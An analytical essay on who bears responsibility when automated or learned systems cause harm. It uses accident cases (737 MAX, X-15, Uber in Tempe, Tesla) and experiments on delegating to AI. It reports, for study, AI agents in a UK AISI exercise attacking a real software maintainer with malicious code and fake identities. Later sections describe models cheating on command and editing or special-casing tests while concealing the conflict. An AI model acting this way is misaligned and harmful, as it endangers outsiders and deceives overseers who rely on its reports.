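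### A learned controller for fusion plasma

One of the most demanding uses of a learned controller is in the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine used in fusion research. It uses magnetic fields to keep a plasma, a very hot electrically charged gas, away from its walls. Tall plasmas are unstable and would quickly drift into the wall without constant correction. Engineers usually design separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape.

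*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) describes a single neural network that controlled the plasma in a Swiss tokamak by setting the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The researchers, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, trained the network in a simulator and then ran it on the real machine with its weights fixed. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed over to the network at a preset time.

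The researchers configured the policy through its reward, training the network to match the current, position and shape they specified. To get a different shape, they changed the targets and trained again. In one experiment, the network held two separate plasmas in the machine at once. They also used penalties, and ended simulated runs early, to keep the policy away from conditions that the simulator modelled poorly. Designers who know where their simulator is weak can therefore train a policy to avoid those conditions, although a penalty in training doesn't guarantee that it will.

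Later work took the same approach. In 2023 Tracey and colleagues reported controlling the plasma's shape up to 65% more accurately and cutting training time to a third or less. In 2024 Seo and colleagues used reinforcement learning on an American tokamak to avoid tearing, an instability that can end the plasma. They rewarded the model for high pressure as long as a second network's estimate of the tearing risk stayed below a threshold they chose.

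These cases support the instrument view in a favourable setting. The designers could state their goals in numbers, measure the results thousands of times a second and compare them with well-understood physics. They relied on simulation and experiments rather than a Lyapunov proof for the whole machine. That is easier to justify on a research tokamak than in a power station, because losing a plasma usually ruins only one experiment lasting a few seconds. If a policy went wrong, it would be fairly easy to identify who had set its targets and allowed it to run.

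### What standards and regulators ask for

Standards bodies have started to set out what careful work on learned components involves. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, deals with functional safety, the engineering of equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The second case is the general form of the takeover arrangement. As a technical report, TR 5469 describes risks and methods but sets no requirements for companies to meet.

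Its successor, TS 22440, has three parts, which cover requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on a committee draft of the third closed in April 2026. The proposed scope keeps the three uses of AI and adds the effect of security threats on safety. Until the requirements are final, a designer can follow the report's methods and still have no agreed standard to point to after an accident. This is relevant to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's objection that nobody has yet set a standard of reasonable care for AI.

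Aviation regulators ask for evidence about a learned model's training that they would not need for a hand-written program. In the second issue of its machine learning guidance, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and document and check the training as well as the finished software. This issue covers only systems that assist people or work with them, and only models whose weights are fixed at approval. It excludes reinforcement learning, the method used to train the plasma controller. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on turning its guidance into detailed specifications.

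The aircraft industry hopes that proofs will supply some of this evidence. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, with networks that estimate how much longer a part such as a hydraulic pump will last. Verifiers check, for example, whether the estimate moves in the right direction when the sensor readings shift. Such a proof would rule out one kind of absurd answer, but it would not establish that the estimate is accurate.

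Every update to a learned model creates a partly untested model, a problem the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has addressed for medical devices. Its final guidance from December 2024 lets the maker of a device that uses AI submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop, test and release each one, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. For instance, the company could train a clinic's diagnostic model on images from a new camera, if the updated model passed the tests set out in the plan.

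This resembles how an engineer calculates a safe range for a gain and lets the operator adjust it within that range, except that here the evidence comes mostly from tests. It also weakens one of Matthias's excuses. A manufacturer that has listed the permitted changes and the tests for each can hardly say, after a patient is harmed, that the model had changed in ways it could not control. If it released an update outside the plan or skipped a test, investigators can examine that specific decision and find out who made it.

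## What designers and operators could have prevented in recorded failures

Accident investigators can demand documents and question witnesses, so their reports often give a detailed account of what designers and operators knew and did. The five cases below involve an airliner, an experimental rocket plane, two cars with learned parts and a language-model agent under test. For each case, the questions are what people had configured and who chose it, who knew of the hazard, who could have intervened in time, and who was held accountable for the result.

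All five cases were investigated because they went badly, and nobody counts the journeys on which the same weakness did no harm. The cases therefore cannot show how often such failures happen or whether learned systems fail more often than hand-written ones. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they did at the time. But a few cases can still disprove a general claim, such as that blame is easy to settle whenever people wrote the rules.

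### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which made the nose tend to rise too far in some manoeuvres. Boeing's engineers countered this with a program called MCAS. When a vane on the side of the fuselage indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS contained no learned model, and engineers wrote all its rules.

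On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack vane on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. The flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain corrected it more than twenty times, but the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a vane failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX soon after take-off, and 157 people died. In both crashes, MCAS followed its rules for the measurement it received, as a thermostat does when ovens heat the wall it is mounted on.

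The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS read only one. An early version could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act again after each correction by the pilot. The tail could travel a little under 5 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected movements would take it to its limit.

Some Boeing employees had seen signs of the danger. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated when it should not have, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis still assumed that pilots would respond within a few seconds. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing also asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of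 the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

Pilots could stop MCAS by using two switches to cut power to the motor that moved the tail. A different crew had done this on the same Lion Air jet the day before it crashed, with help from an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. But they did not know that MCAS existed, and they left the next crew an incomplete report. The Ethiopian crew had the instructions Boeing issued after the first crash, and they used the switches. But the plane was flying so fast that they could not turn the hand wheel that moved the tail against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

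Boeing and the FAA had far more time to act. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came more than four months after the first. The version of MCAS that the FAA eventually approved has two changes, neither of which required new science. It compares the readings from the two vanes and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

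In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive said that the pilots had not completely followed the company's procedures. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including compensation to airlines and victims' families, to resolve a federal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors tried one employee, a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. A judge dismissed the charge against the company in November 2025 at the government's request. No individual was convicted, although people had written every line of MCAS.

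### The X-15

The controller in the X-15 rocket plane came closer to learning, because it set its own gain in flight. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to tremble slightly, then lowered it, which kept the gain near the highest level conditions allowed.

On 15 November 1967 the test pilot Michael Adams flew the X-15 to about 266,000 feet. On the way up, an electrical disturbance, which investigators traced to an onboard experiment, degraded the controls. One of Adams's instruments could show either roll or sideslip, depending on a switch. He apparently mistook one for the other and steered further off his heading, and the aircraft went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin, but the controller then began swinging the tail surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. It should have reduced its gain in response to this oscillation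 but did not, and the aircraft broke up, killing him.

The accident board attributed the accident to a combination of Adams's distraction, his misreading of the instrument, possible vertigo, the electrical fault and the controller's behaviour. The ground team could not have warned him that he was off his heading, because they had no instrument that showed it. The board recommended adding one and screening pilots for susceptibility to vertigo.

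The controller's designers had a better excuse than Boeing's designers, since the theory needed to prove such a system stable did not yet exist. In 2010 Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky simulated the flight with an adaptive controller based on later theory, and the simulated aircraft stayed under control. But engineers in 1967 could easily have built a heading display on the ground without understanding the adaptive controller.

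### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can protect an automated system as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had little control over it, and the reputation of the technology and its makers survives. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed only that the controls had signalled a valve to close. The operators thought the valve had closed, but it had stuck open and cooling water was escaping. Early accounts concentrated on the operators' errors.

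Elish's argument requires that the operator had little control as well as being blamed, since operators are sometimes at fault. The remark by Boeing's chief executive fits her description well in the case of the Lion Air pilots, who had not been told about MCAS. Adams's case fits it less well, because his instrument worked and he misread it, though its design made it easy to misread.

### The death in Tempe

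On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking at her phone.

In its 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its classifier then labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to calculate that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

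About 1.2 seconds before impact, the system registered that a collision was likely. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to stop false alarms from making the car brake erratically. After the delay, the car began to slow gently and sounded an alarm, and it hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. At 44 miles an hour, the car covered about 24 metres in 1.2 seconds. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 metres per second squared over that distance would have reduced its speed to about 17 miles an hour. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 110 metres away and needed about 28 metres to stop.

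The classifier may have been the least predictable part of the car, but its changing labels need not have led to a death. People wrote the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions when her label changed, and they chose the delay before braking. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. In simulations Volvo ran for the investigation, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the scene and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

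The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with the complacency that sets in when a machine usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. Its cars recorded their operators on video, but managers seldom checked the recordings.

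An Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which settled with members of Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. She was at fault, because she could have put the phone away. But she was the only one criminally punished, although she had the least say over the car's configuration, which supports Elish's concern. People find it hard to pay attention for hours to a machine that rarely requires intervention, and Uber's managers could have checked whether their operators were doing so.

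### Benavides v. Tesla

Vasquez was employed to supervise a test. A private owner who uses driver assistance has a similar task, usually without training. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026), a short Chinese news item based on an Electrek report, describes one such case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

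McGee knew that he had looked away from the road, and only he could have braked in the last few seconds. Tesla's lawyers also stressed that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. But Tesla had decided where drivers could use Autopilot and how closely the car would check their attention. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and other manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla had about a year and a half to act on that recommendation before McGee's crash.

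In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. 凤凰网 reports that in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

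The jury's division of fault allows for both a careless user and a designer who could have expected carelessness. It differs sharply from the outcome in Tempe, where Uber had more control over its car and its operator than Tesla had over McGee. This is partly because the Florida case was a civil trial, in which a jury could divide fault, while a criminal court decides whether a particular defendant is guilty. The verdict is also only one jury's decision, and an appeal could change it.

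### Claude Mythos 5 and the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven AI models. In each run, an agent tried to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

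AISI had chosen most of the conditions that made this possible. It left internet access on so that the agents could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also turned off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was then standard in AISI's cyber tests. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

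Other conditions were oversights. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought it necessary with models trained to behave well. Nobody monitored the runs with purpose-built tools. Some prompts mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the data. Mythos 5 received such a prompt in ten runs and attacked the forbidden network in seven of them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI found that the agent also went beyond the exercise in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the error does not explain every case.

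The other models' runs are evidence that the settings were not the only cause. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The comparison is imperfect because the runs used two different networks and prompts with different errors. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that Mythos 5 was more inclined than the others to act this way.

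Researchers at both organisations then replayed the worst run with simulated responses in place of the internet. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic restarted the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. The rate fell to 13% when the researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. A similar correction barely helped once the attack was under way. The model stopped by itself in 2% of those replays, and in 5% when the transcript made clear that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" explains this.

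*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's replays, which started just before the agent submitted the code. On long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's work into a summary, from which the agent continues. The original summary had described real people as simulated. The researchers corrected that wording and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

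An explicit instruction from AISI might therefore have prevented most such attacks, but an operator could not have relied on it. The test is also an imperfect guide because the instruction appeared in a summary, and operators usually put such instructions in the prompt. Asking the model about its plans would have been an even weaker safeguard. When the researchers asked it separately, Mythos 5 often said that attacking would harm a real person, in the same circumstances where it attacked.

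The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were poor. In 90% of its answers to a direct question, it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the task continue. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped to finish tasks, whether or not it was true, but they lack the information about Anthropic's training to settle this. If they are right, the disposition came from the same kind of flawed objective that rewards a model for cheating on its tests.

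AISI writes that it did not anticipate the extent or severity of this behaviour, and Anthropic said it had not seen such social engineering of real people in any earlier incident or internal test. Yet harm to somebody on the open internet was a foreseeable kind of accident, because AISI was deliberately running capable hacking agents with their filters off. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It admits that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

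It is harder to judge how much Anthropic could have known. After the incident, AISI built 100 simulated scenarios that tempted models to attack outsiders in a similar way. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. The right test would find behaviour as common as Mythos 5's easily. If every scenario had the same 60% rate, a set of five runs would miss it only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). Anthropic could have built such a test before release, but it would not have had the incident to base it on, as AISI did.

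Two of Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, almost never attacked in these scenarios. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. An operator would be unwise to rely on the improvement until somebody resolves this.

The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Until then, only outsiders had obstructed the agent, including the maintainer and a member of the public who opened suspicious code in a secure environment. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

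In August AISI published its own account, accepting that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and introduced tighter internet controls, live monitoring and checks on test design before resuming most of its work. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The model cannot answer for that conduct, so the description leaves open what Anthropic itself should have done.

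Earlier incidents help to separate the effects of the settings from those of the model's disposition. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems after an error in an outside company's test environment connected them to the internet. Anthropic explains that people had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. An agent that believed this had a much better reason to break in than Mythos 5 had in AISI's test, and more of the fault lay with whoever built the environment.

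### Responsibility and the power to prevent

Elish's criticism suggests that responsibility should follow the power to prevent harm. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) similarly tells engineers to assign responsibility only where control exists. This seems fair because it spares people who could have done nothing, and useful because it gives those who can prevent harm a reason to take care. The five cases show who had that power and how far responsibility fell on them.

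| Case | Choices that mattered | Who knew of the hazard | Who could still have stopped it | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Boeing used one sensor and left MCAS out of the manual | Some Boeing staff; Boeing and the FAA after the first crash | Pilots, with difficulty; Boeing and the FAA between the crashes | Boeing paid; no individual was convicted |
| X-15 | Engineers used an adaptive gain without a proof of stability; the ground team had no heading display | Unclear | Adams, for a short time | Nobody in court; the board's findings stressed Adams's errors |
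| Tempe | Uber delayed braking, turned off Volvo's system and cut the crew to one | Uber's managers, at least in general terms | Vasquez | Vasquez on a criminal charge; Uber by settlement |
| Benavides | Tesla set few limits on where Autopilot worked; McGee looked away | Tesla, from the NTSB's advice; McGee | McGee | Tesla for 33% of the fault, McGee for 67% |
| AISI | AISI opened the internet and turned off filters; Anthropic trained the model | Nobody foresaw its severity; AISI knew the general risk | AISI's staff, the maintainer | AISI publicly accepted part of the responsibility |

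The Lion Air case shows that people have the power to prevent a failure only if they know enough to use it. The pilots had two switches that would have saved them, but they did not know what was moving the tail. If having a working switch were enough to make someone responsible, a manufacturer could shift the blame by installing one without explaining anything.

People can also give up their power to prevent harm. Nobody at Uber could have prevented the Tempe crash in its last second, because Uber's managers had already chosen the delay, turned off the Volvo's automatic braking and removed the second operator. AISI's staff could not stop the attack because they were not watching it. If responsibility depended only on who could act at the end, organisations could reduce theirs by supervising less, and the last person left would take the blame. The principle therefore has to cover the power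 people had when they configured the system as well as when it failed.

Being able to prevent harm does not by itself create a duty, however. The maintainer of the software project was able to stop the malicious code, and did. If he had been tired and accepted it, few people would have thought him as responsible as AISI or Anthropic, because he had not agreed to take part in a test and gained nothing from it. The off-duty pilot on the earlier Lion Air flight was also able to help, but the design should not have depended on his being there. Under a fair version of the principle, those who created the risk or accepted the job of controlling it would owe more than others.

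The principle also doesn't settle how to divide responsibility when several parties could each have prevented the harm. AISI could have blocked access to outside systems, which would have kept even a badly disposed model from reaching the maintainer. Anthropic could perhaps have trained a model that left outsiders alone, as the five models with no recorded actions did under broadly the same settings. Neither organisation can excuse itself by pointing to the other, since each could have acted on its own. Dividing the fault between them, as the Florida jury did between Tesla and McGee, requires a further standard, such as how easy and reliable each precaution was.

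By that standard, AISI bears more of the responsibility for the July incident. The precaution available to AISI was well known and did not depend on understanding the model. AISI (2026) has since adopted this position, writing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Anthropic did not choose the settings, and AISI had deliberately removed some safeguards.

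An ordinary business that uses an agent, by contrast, cannot see how the model was trained and may need to give the agent internet access for its work. The business can limit the agent's permissions, but an agent that can send email can also deceive the recipient. Only the designer can change the model's disposition to deceive, and one change would protect the people who might be contacted by thousands of operators' agents.

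## What people do, and whom they blame, when machines are given goals

Operators decide what to ask a machine to do, and designers decide how operators can give those instructions. When a machine cheats, its training may be at fault, but its operator may also have wanted it to cheat and found a way to get that result without saying so. Accident reports seldom reveal such wishes, but experiments can, because researchers can give participants the same incentive to cheat, vary only how they instruct the machine, and count how many cheat.

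### Rules, examples and a dial

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed each participant ten die rolls on a screen and paid them one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

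| Condition | What participants did | Share who chose full honesty |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll themselves | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

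In the second study, with 801 people, those offered a machine could also choose to report for themselves. About half used the machine, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

The lowest figure needs care because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. A participant who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time, and people often choose a middle position on any scale. But random setting would also have put only 14% of participants at full profit. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated did so as much as possible, which is at least 28% of everyone who used the dial. The main results also held when the researchers compared people's reported totals instead of classing people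 as honest or dishonest.

The machines were simple programs. With the dial, for example, the program changed randomly chosen reports until they added up to a target between 35 and 60. The two studies are therefore evidence about how people give instructions, not about what learned models do with them.

### The appeal of a vague instruction

Köbis and colleagues attribute the results to people's dislike of seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest. To cheat by writing rules, a person has to spell out the lie, such as "if the die shows 1, report 6". Turning a dial towards profit leaves those details to the machine, so cheating feels less dishonest and more people do it.

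When the researchers showed the three data sets to a separate group, the most common prediction of what the machine would do was correct for each set. So participants who chose the "always six" data could foresee the result, as the knowledge condition for blame requires.

The evidence about motive is weaker. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to hand over the task when the instructions could be vague, but about half did so whatever the method. Answers to questions about guilt and other feelings showed no clear pattern. The researchers also didn't expect honesty to fall from 95% to 75% when people used explicit rules, which leave no room for vagueness. Some of the effect therefore seems to come simply from handing over the task.

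People also use other people in this way. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) cites an experiment on sharing money in which people tended to choose the human agents who would give away the least. The paper itself found that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game about a shared danger, so delegation doesn't always make people behave worse.

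### Requests in ordinary language

In their third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for a human agent and for a machine. They then recruited 975 others to act as the human agents and paid them a bonus for doing what the writers intended. The writers said they had asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, close to the rate with explicit rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people.

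The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that when the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In a further round, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%.

A fourth study used a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35% tax on it would go to the Red Cross. Human agents complied with 26% of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 with 61%. The working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues reports that human agents and GPT-4 each declared the full income in 35% of cases, but human agents declared part of it in another 39%, compared with only 4% for GPT-4. In this game, people were no more likely than GPT-4 to refuse outright, but they were much more likely to cheat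 by less than they had been told to.

Either kind of reluctance limits the harm a dishonest manager can do. If ten managers gave orders to cheat as much as possible, then at the die-roll rates human clerks would carry out about four of the orders and GPT-4 about nine. A company that replaces its clerks with agents loses their reluctance, a safeguard nobody designed, and has to supply something in its place.

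Köbis and colleagues tested three warnings: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that false reports are dishonest, and a ban on misreporting die rolls "under any circumstances". They tried each warning in two places, the model's standing instructions and the end of the user's request, which made six versions. The ban at the end of the request worked best. In the die-roll task, it was the only version that stopped GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 from cheating most of the time, while the older GPT-4 responded well to all six.

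A user who wants to cheat will not add the ban, so the designer or operator of the service has to insert it automatically. They can do this only for kinds of cheating that somebody has thought of. The designer or operator of a tax-filing service can easily predict that some customers will want to hide income, so they would have little excuse for leaving out a ban on it.

### Newer models

The four language models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024. Work on 2026 models tests whether models still cheat to reach a goal, but it uses different tasks, so it doesn't replicate the die-roll results. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One of the five tests contradicted the specification, so no program that followed the specification could pass them all. In one task, the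 program had to recognise palindromes while ignoring punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and also told them that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 120 attempts each. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of attempts, a Qwen model in 69% and a DeepSeek model in 65%, either by editing the test or by writing a special case for it. These three recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it to the user only 27% of the time. Asking them about shortcuts beforehand would not have helped an operator much, because GPT-5.6 had never endorsed one when Ozer and Nti put dilemmas to it in conversation.

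When the researchers added one sentence giving the specification priority over a test that contradicts it, no model cheated in any of 280 attempts. The original instructions conflicted, which partly excuses the models for passing the bad test, but not for hiding it. Adding the sentence also takes very little effort, because the operator can write it without knowing which test is wrong. A note that a human auditor would review every change had no reliable effect.

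In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits and then gave them criminal instructions. Twelve followed the instructions in at least half of the experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the four that resisted, although it had complied with nearly every request to lie about dice. A model's willingness to lie for a few cents is therefore a poor guide to whether it will follow plainly criminal instructions.

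Other agents can influence a model too. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested the same seven models as Ozer and Nti. The DeepSeek model cheated 78% of the time when a fellow agent stayed silent, 45% when that agent behaved honestly and 98% when that agent cheated. The two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 always did.

With differences this large, choosing a model is a way of configuring how the system behaves. An operator who has seen these rates and picks a model that usually cheats can't call the cheating a surprise. Some people would make such a choice deliberately. When Köbis and colleagues let participants select an agent by its past reports, participants preferred dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest machines more readily than fully dishonest people.

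### "I only set the objective"

In the die-roll task, the machine could only report rolls, so false reports were the only way to earn more. Anyone who turned the dial to full profit was asking the machine to lie, and "I only set the objective" would be a very weak excuse. This supports Hilbert's view that choosing a goal expresses an intention, even when the person doesn't specify how the machine should act.

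A person's intention is harder to infer from a goal that can be met honestly. Suppose the travel company tells its booking agent to raise the profit on each trip. The company may hope the agent will find cheaper suppliers, but the agent adds hidden fees instead. We cannot tell from the goal alone whether the company wanted the fees. Better evidence would be whether it had prohibited them, which model it had picked and what it did when the first customers complained. A company that never thought about hidden fees may still have been careless, since profit is an obvious reason to add them.

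A thermostat's dial also sets a goal without specifying how to reach it, but nobody can use it to produce a lie because the furnace can only turn on and off. The excuse of having only set the goal matters more for learned models because they can reach a goal in many more ways, some of which the operator would be ashamed to request openly.

The designer's choice of controls also matters. About 25 of 100 people who instruct the machine by rules will ask for some cheating, compared with about 85 of 100 who use the dial. The additional 60 are still to blame for asking, but a designer who has read these results can foresee that replacing the rules with a dial will lead more people to ask for cheating. The setting was artificial and the stakes were tiny, so the numbers may not carry over to a real product. Köbis and colleagues advise designers to avoid controls that make it easy for people to claim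 they didn't know how the machine would interpret them. They also suggest always giving people the option to do the task themselves, which 74% of participants in the language-model studies said they would prefer in future.

### Blame for crashes under shared control

In other experiments, people judge an accident after the fact. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, described cars that killed a pedestrian while a main driver and a back-up driver shared control. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In one kind of crash, the main driver was on a safe course and the back-up wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In the other, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the back-up failed to step in.

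When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, with no significant difference between people and machines. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the person more, by about 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second. The machine's blame rating, which averaged the ratings for the car and its maker, was 75.6 when it drove alone, 59.5 when it made the same mistake with a human back-up, and 48.5 when it was the back-up to a person. Participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the difference in blame. That difference disappeared in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

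Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, concluded in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public "and perhaps the courts" would tend to absolve the technology, and therefore its manufacturers. He suggested that regulation might have to compensate for this. The Florida jury in the Benavides case did assign twice as much fault to the driver as to Tesla, but Tesla's one-third share still cost it a great deal.

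Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked whether the human driver could have prevented the crash, which Awad's group had not. They gave each of 250 people one of five descriptions of a car that had driven itself for a long time and then suddenly asked its driver to take over. The driver was either attentive or had been distracted, briefly or for longer, by the car's entertainment system or by daydreaming. In every version the driver failed to take control and the car crashed.

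Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but they did not blame the driver any less or the manufacturer any more. On a 100-point scale, they rated the driver's responsibility about 56 points higher than the manufacturer's and 65 points higher than the car's. They blamed a daydreaming driver about as much as one who had chosen to look for a podcast.

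This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, with the public doing the blaming. But Beckers and colleagues asked about responsibility broadly, including legal duties as well as moral blame. Manufacturers' terms of use require the driver to stay ready, and a participant thinking of that duty could reasonably hold the driver responsible even if the driver's ability had declined.

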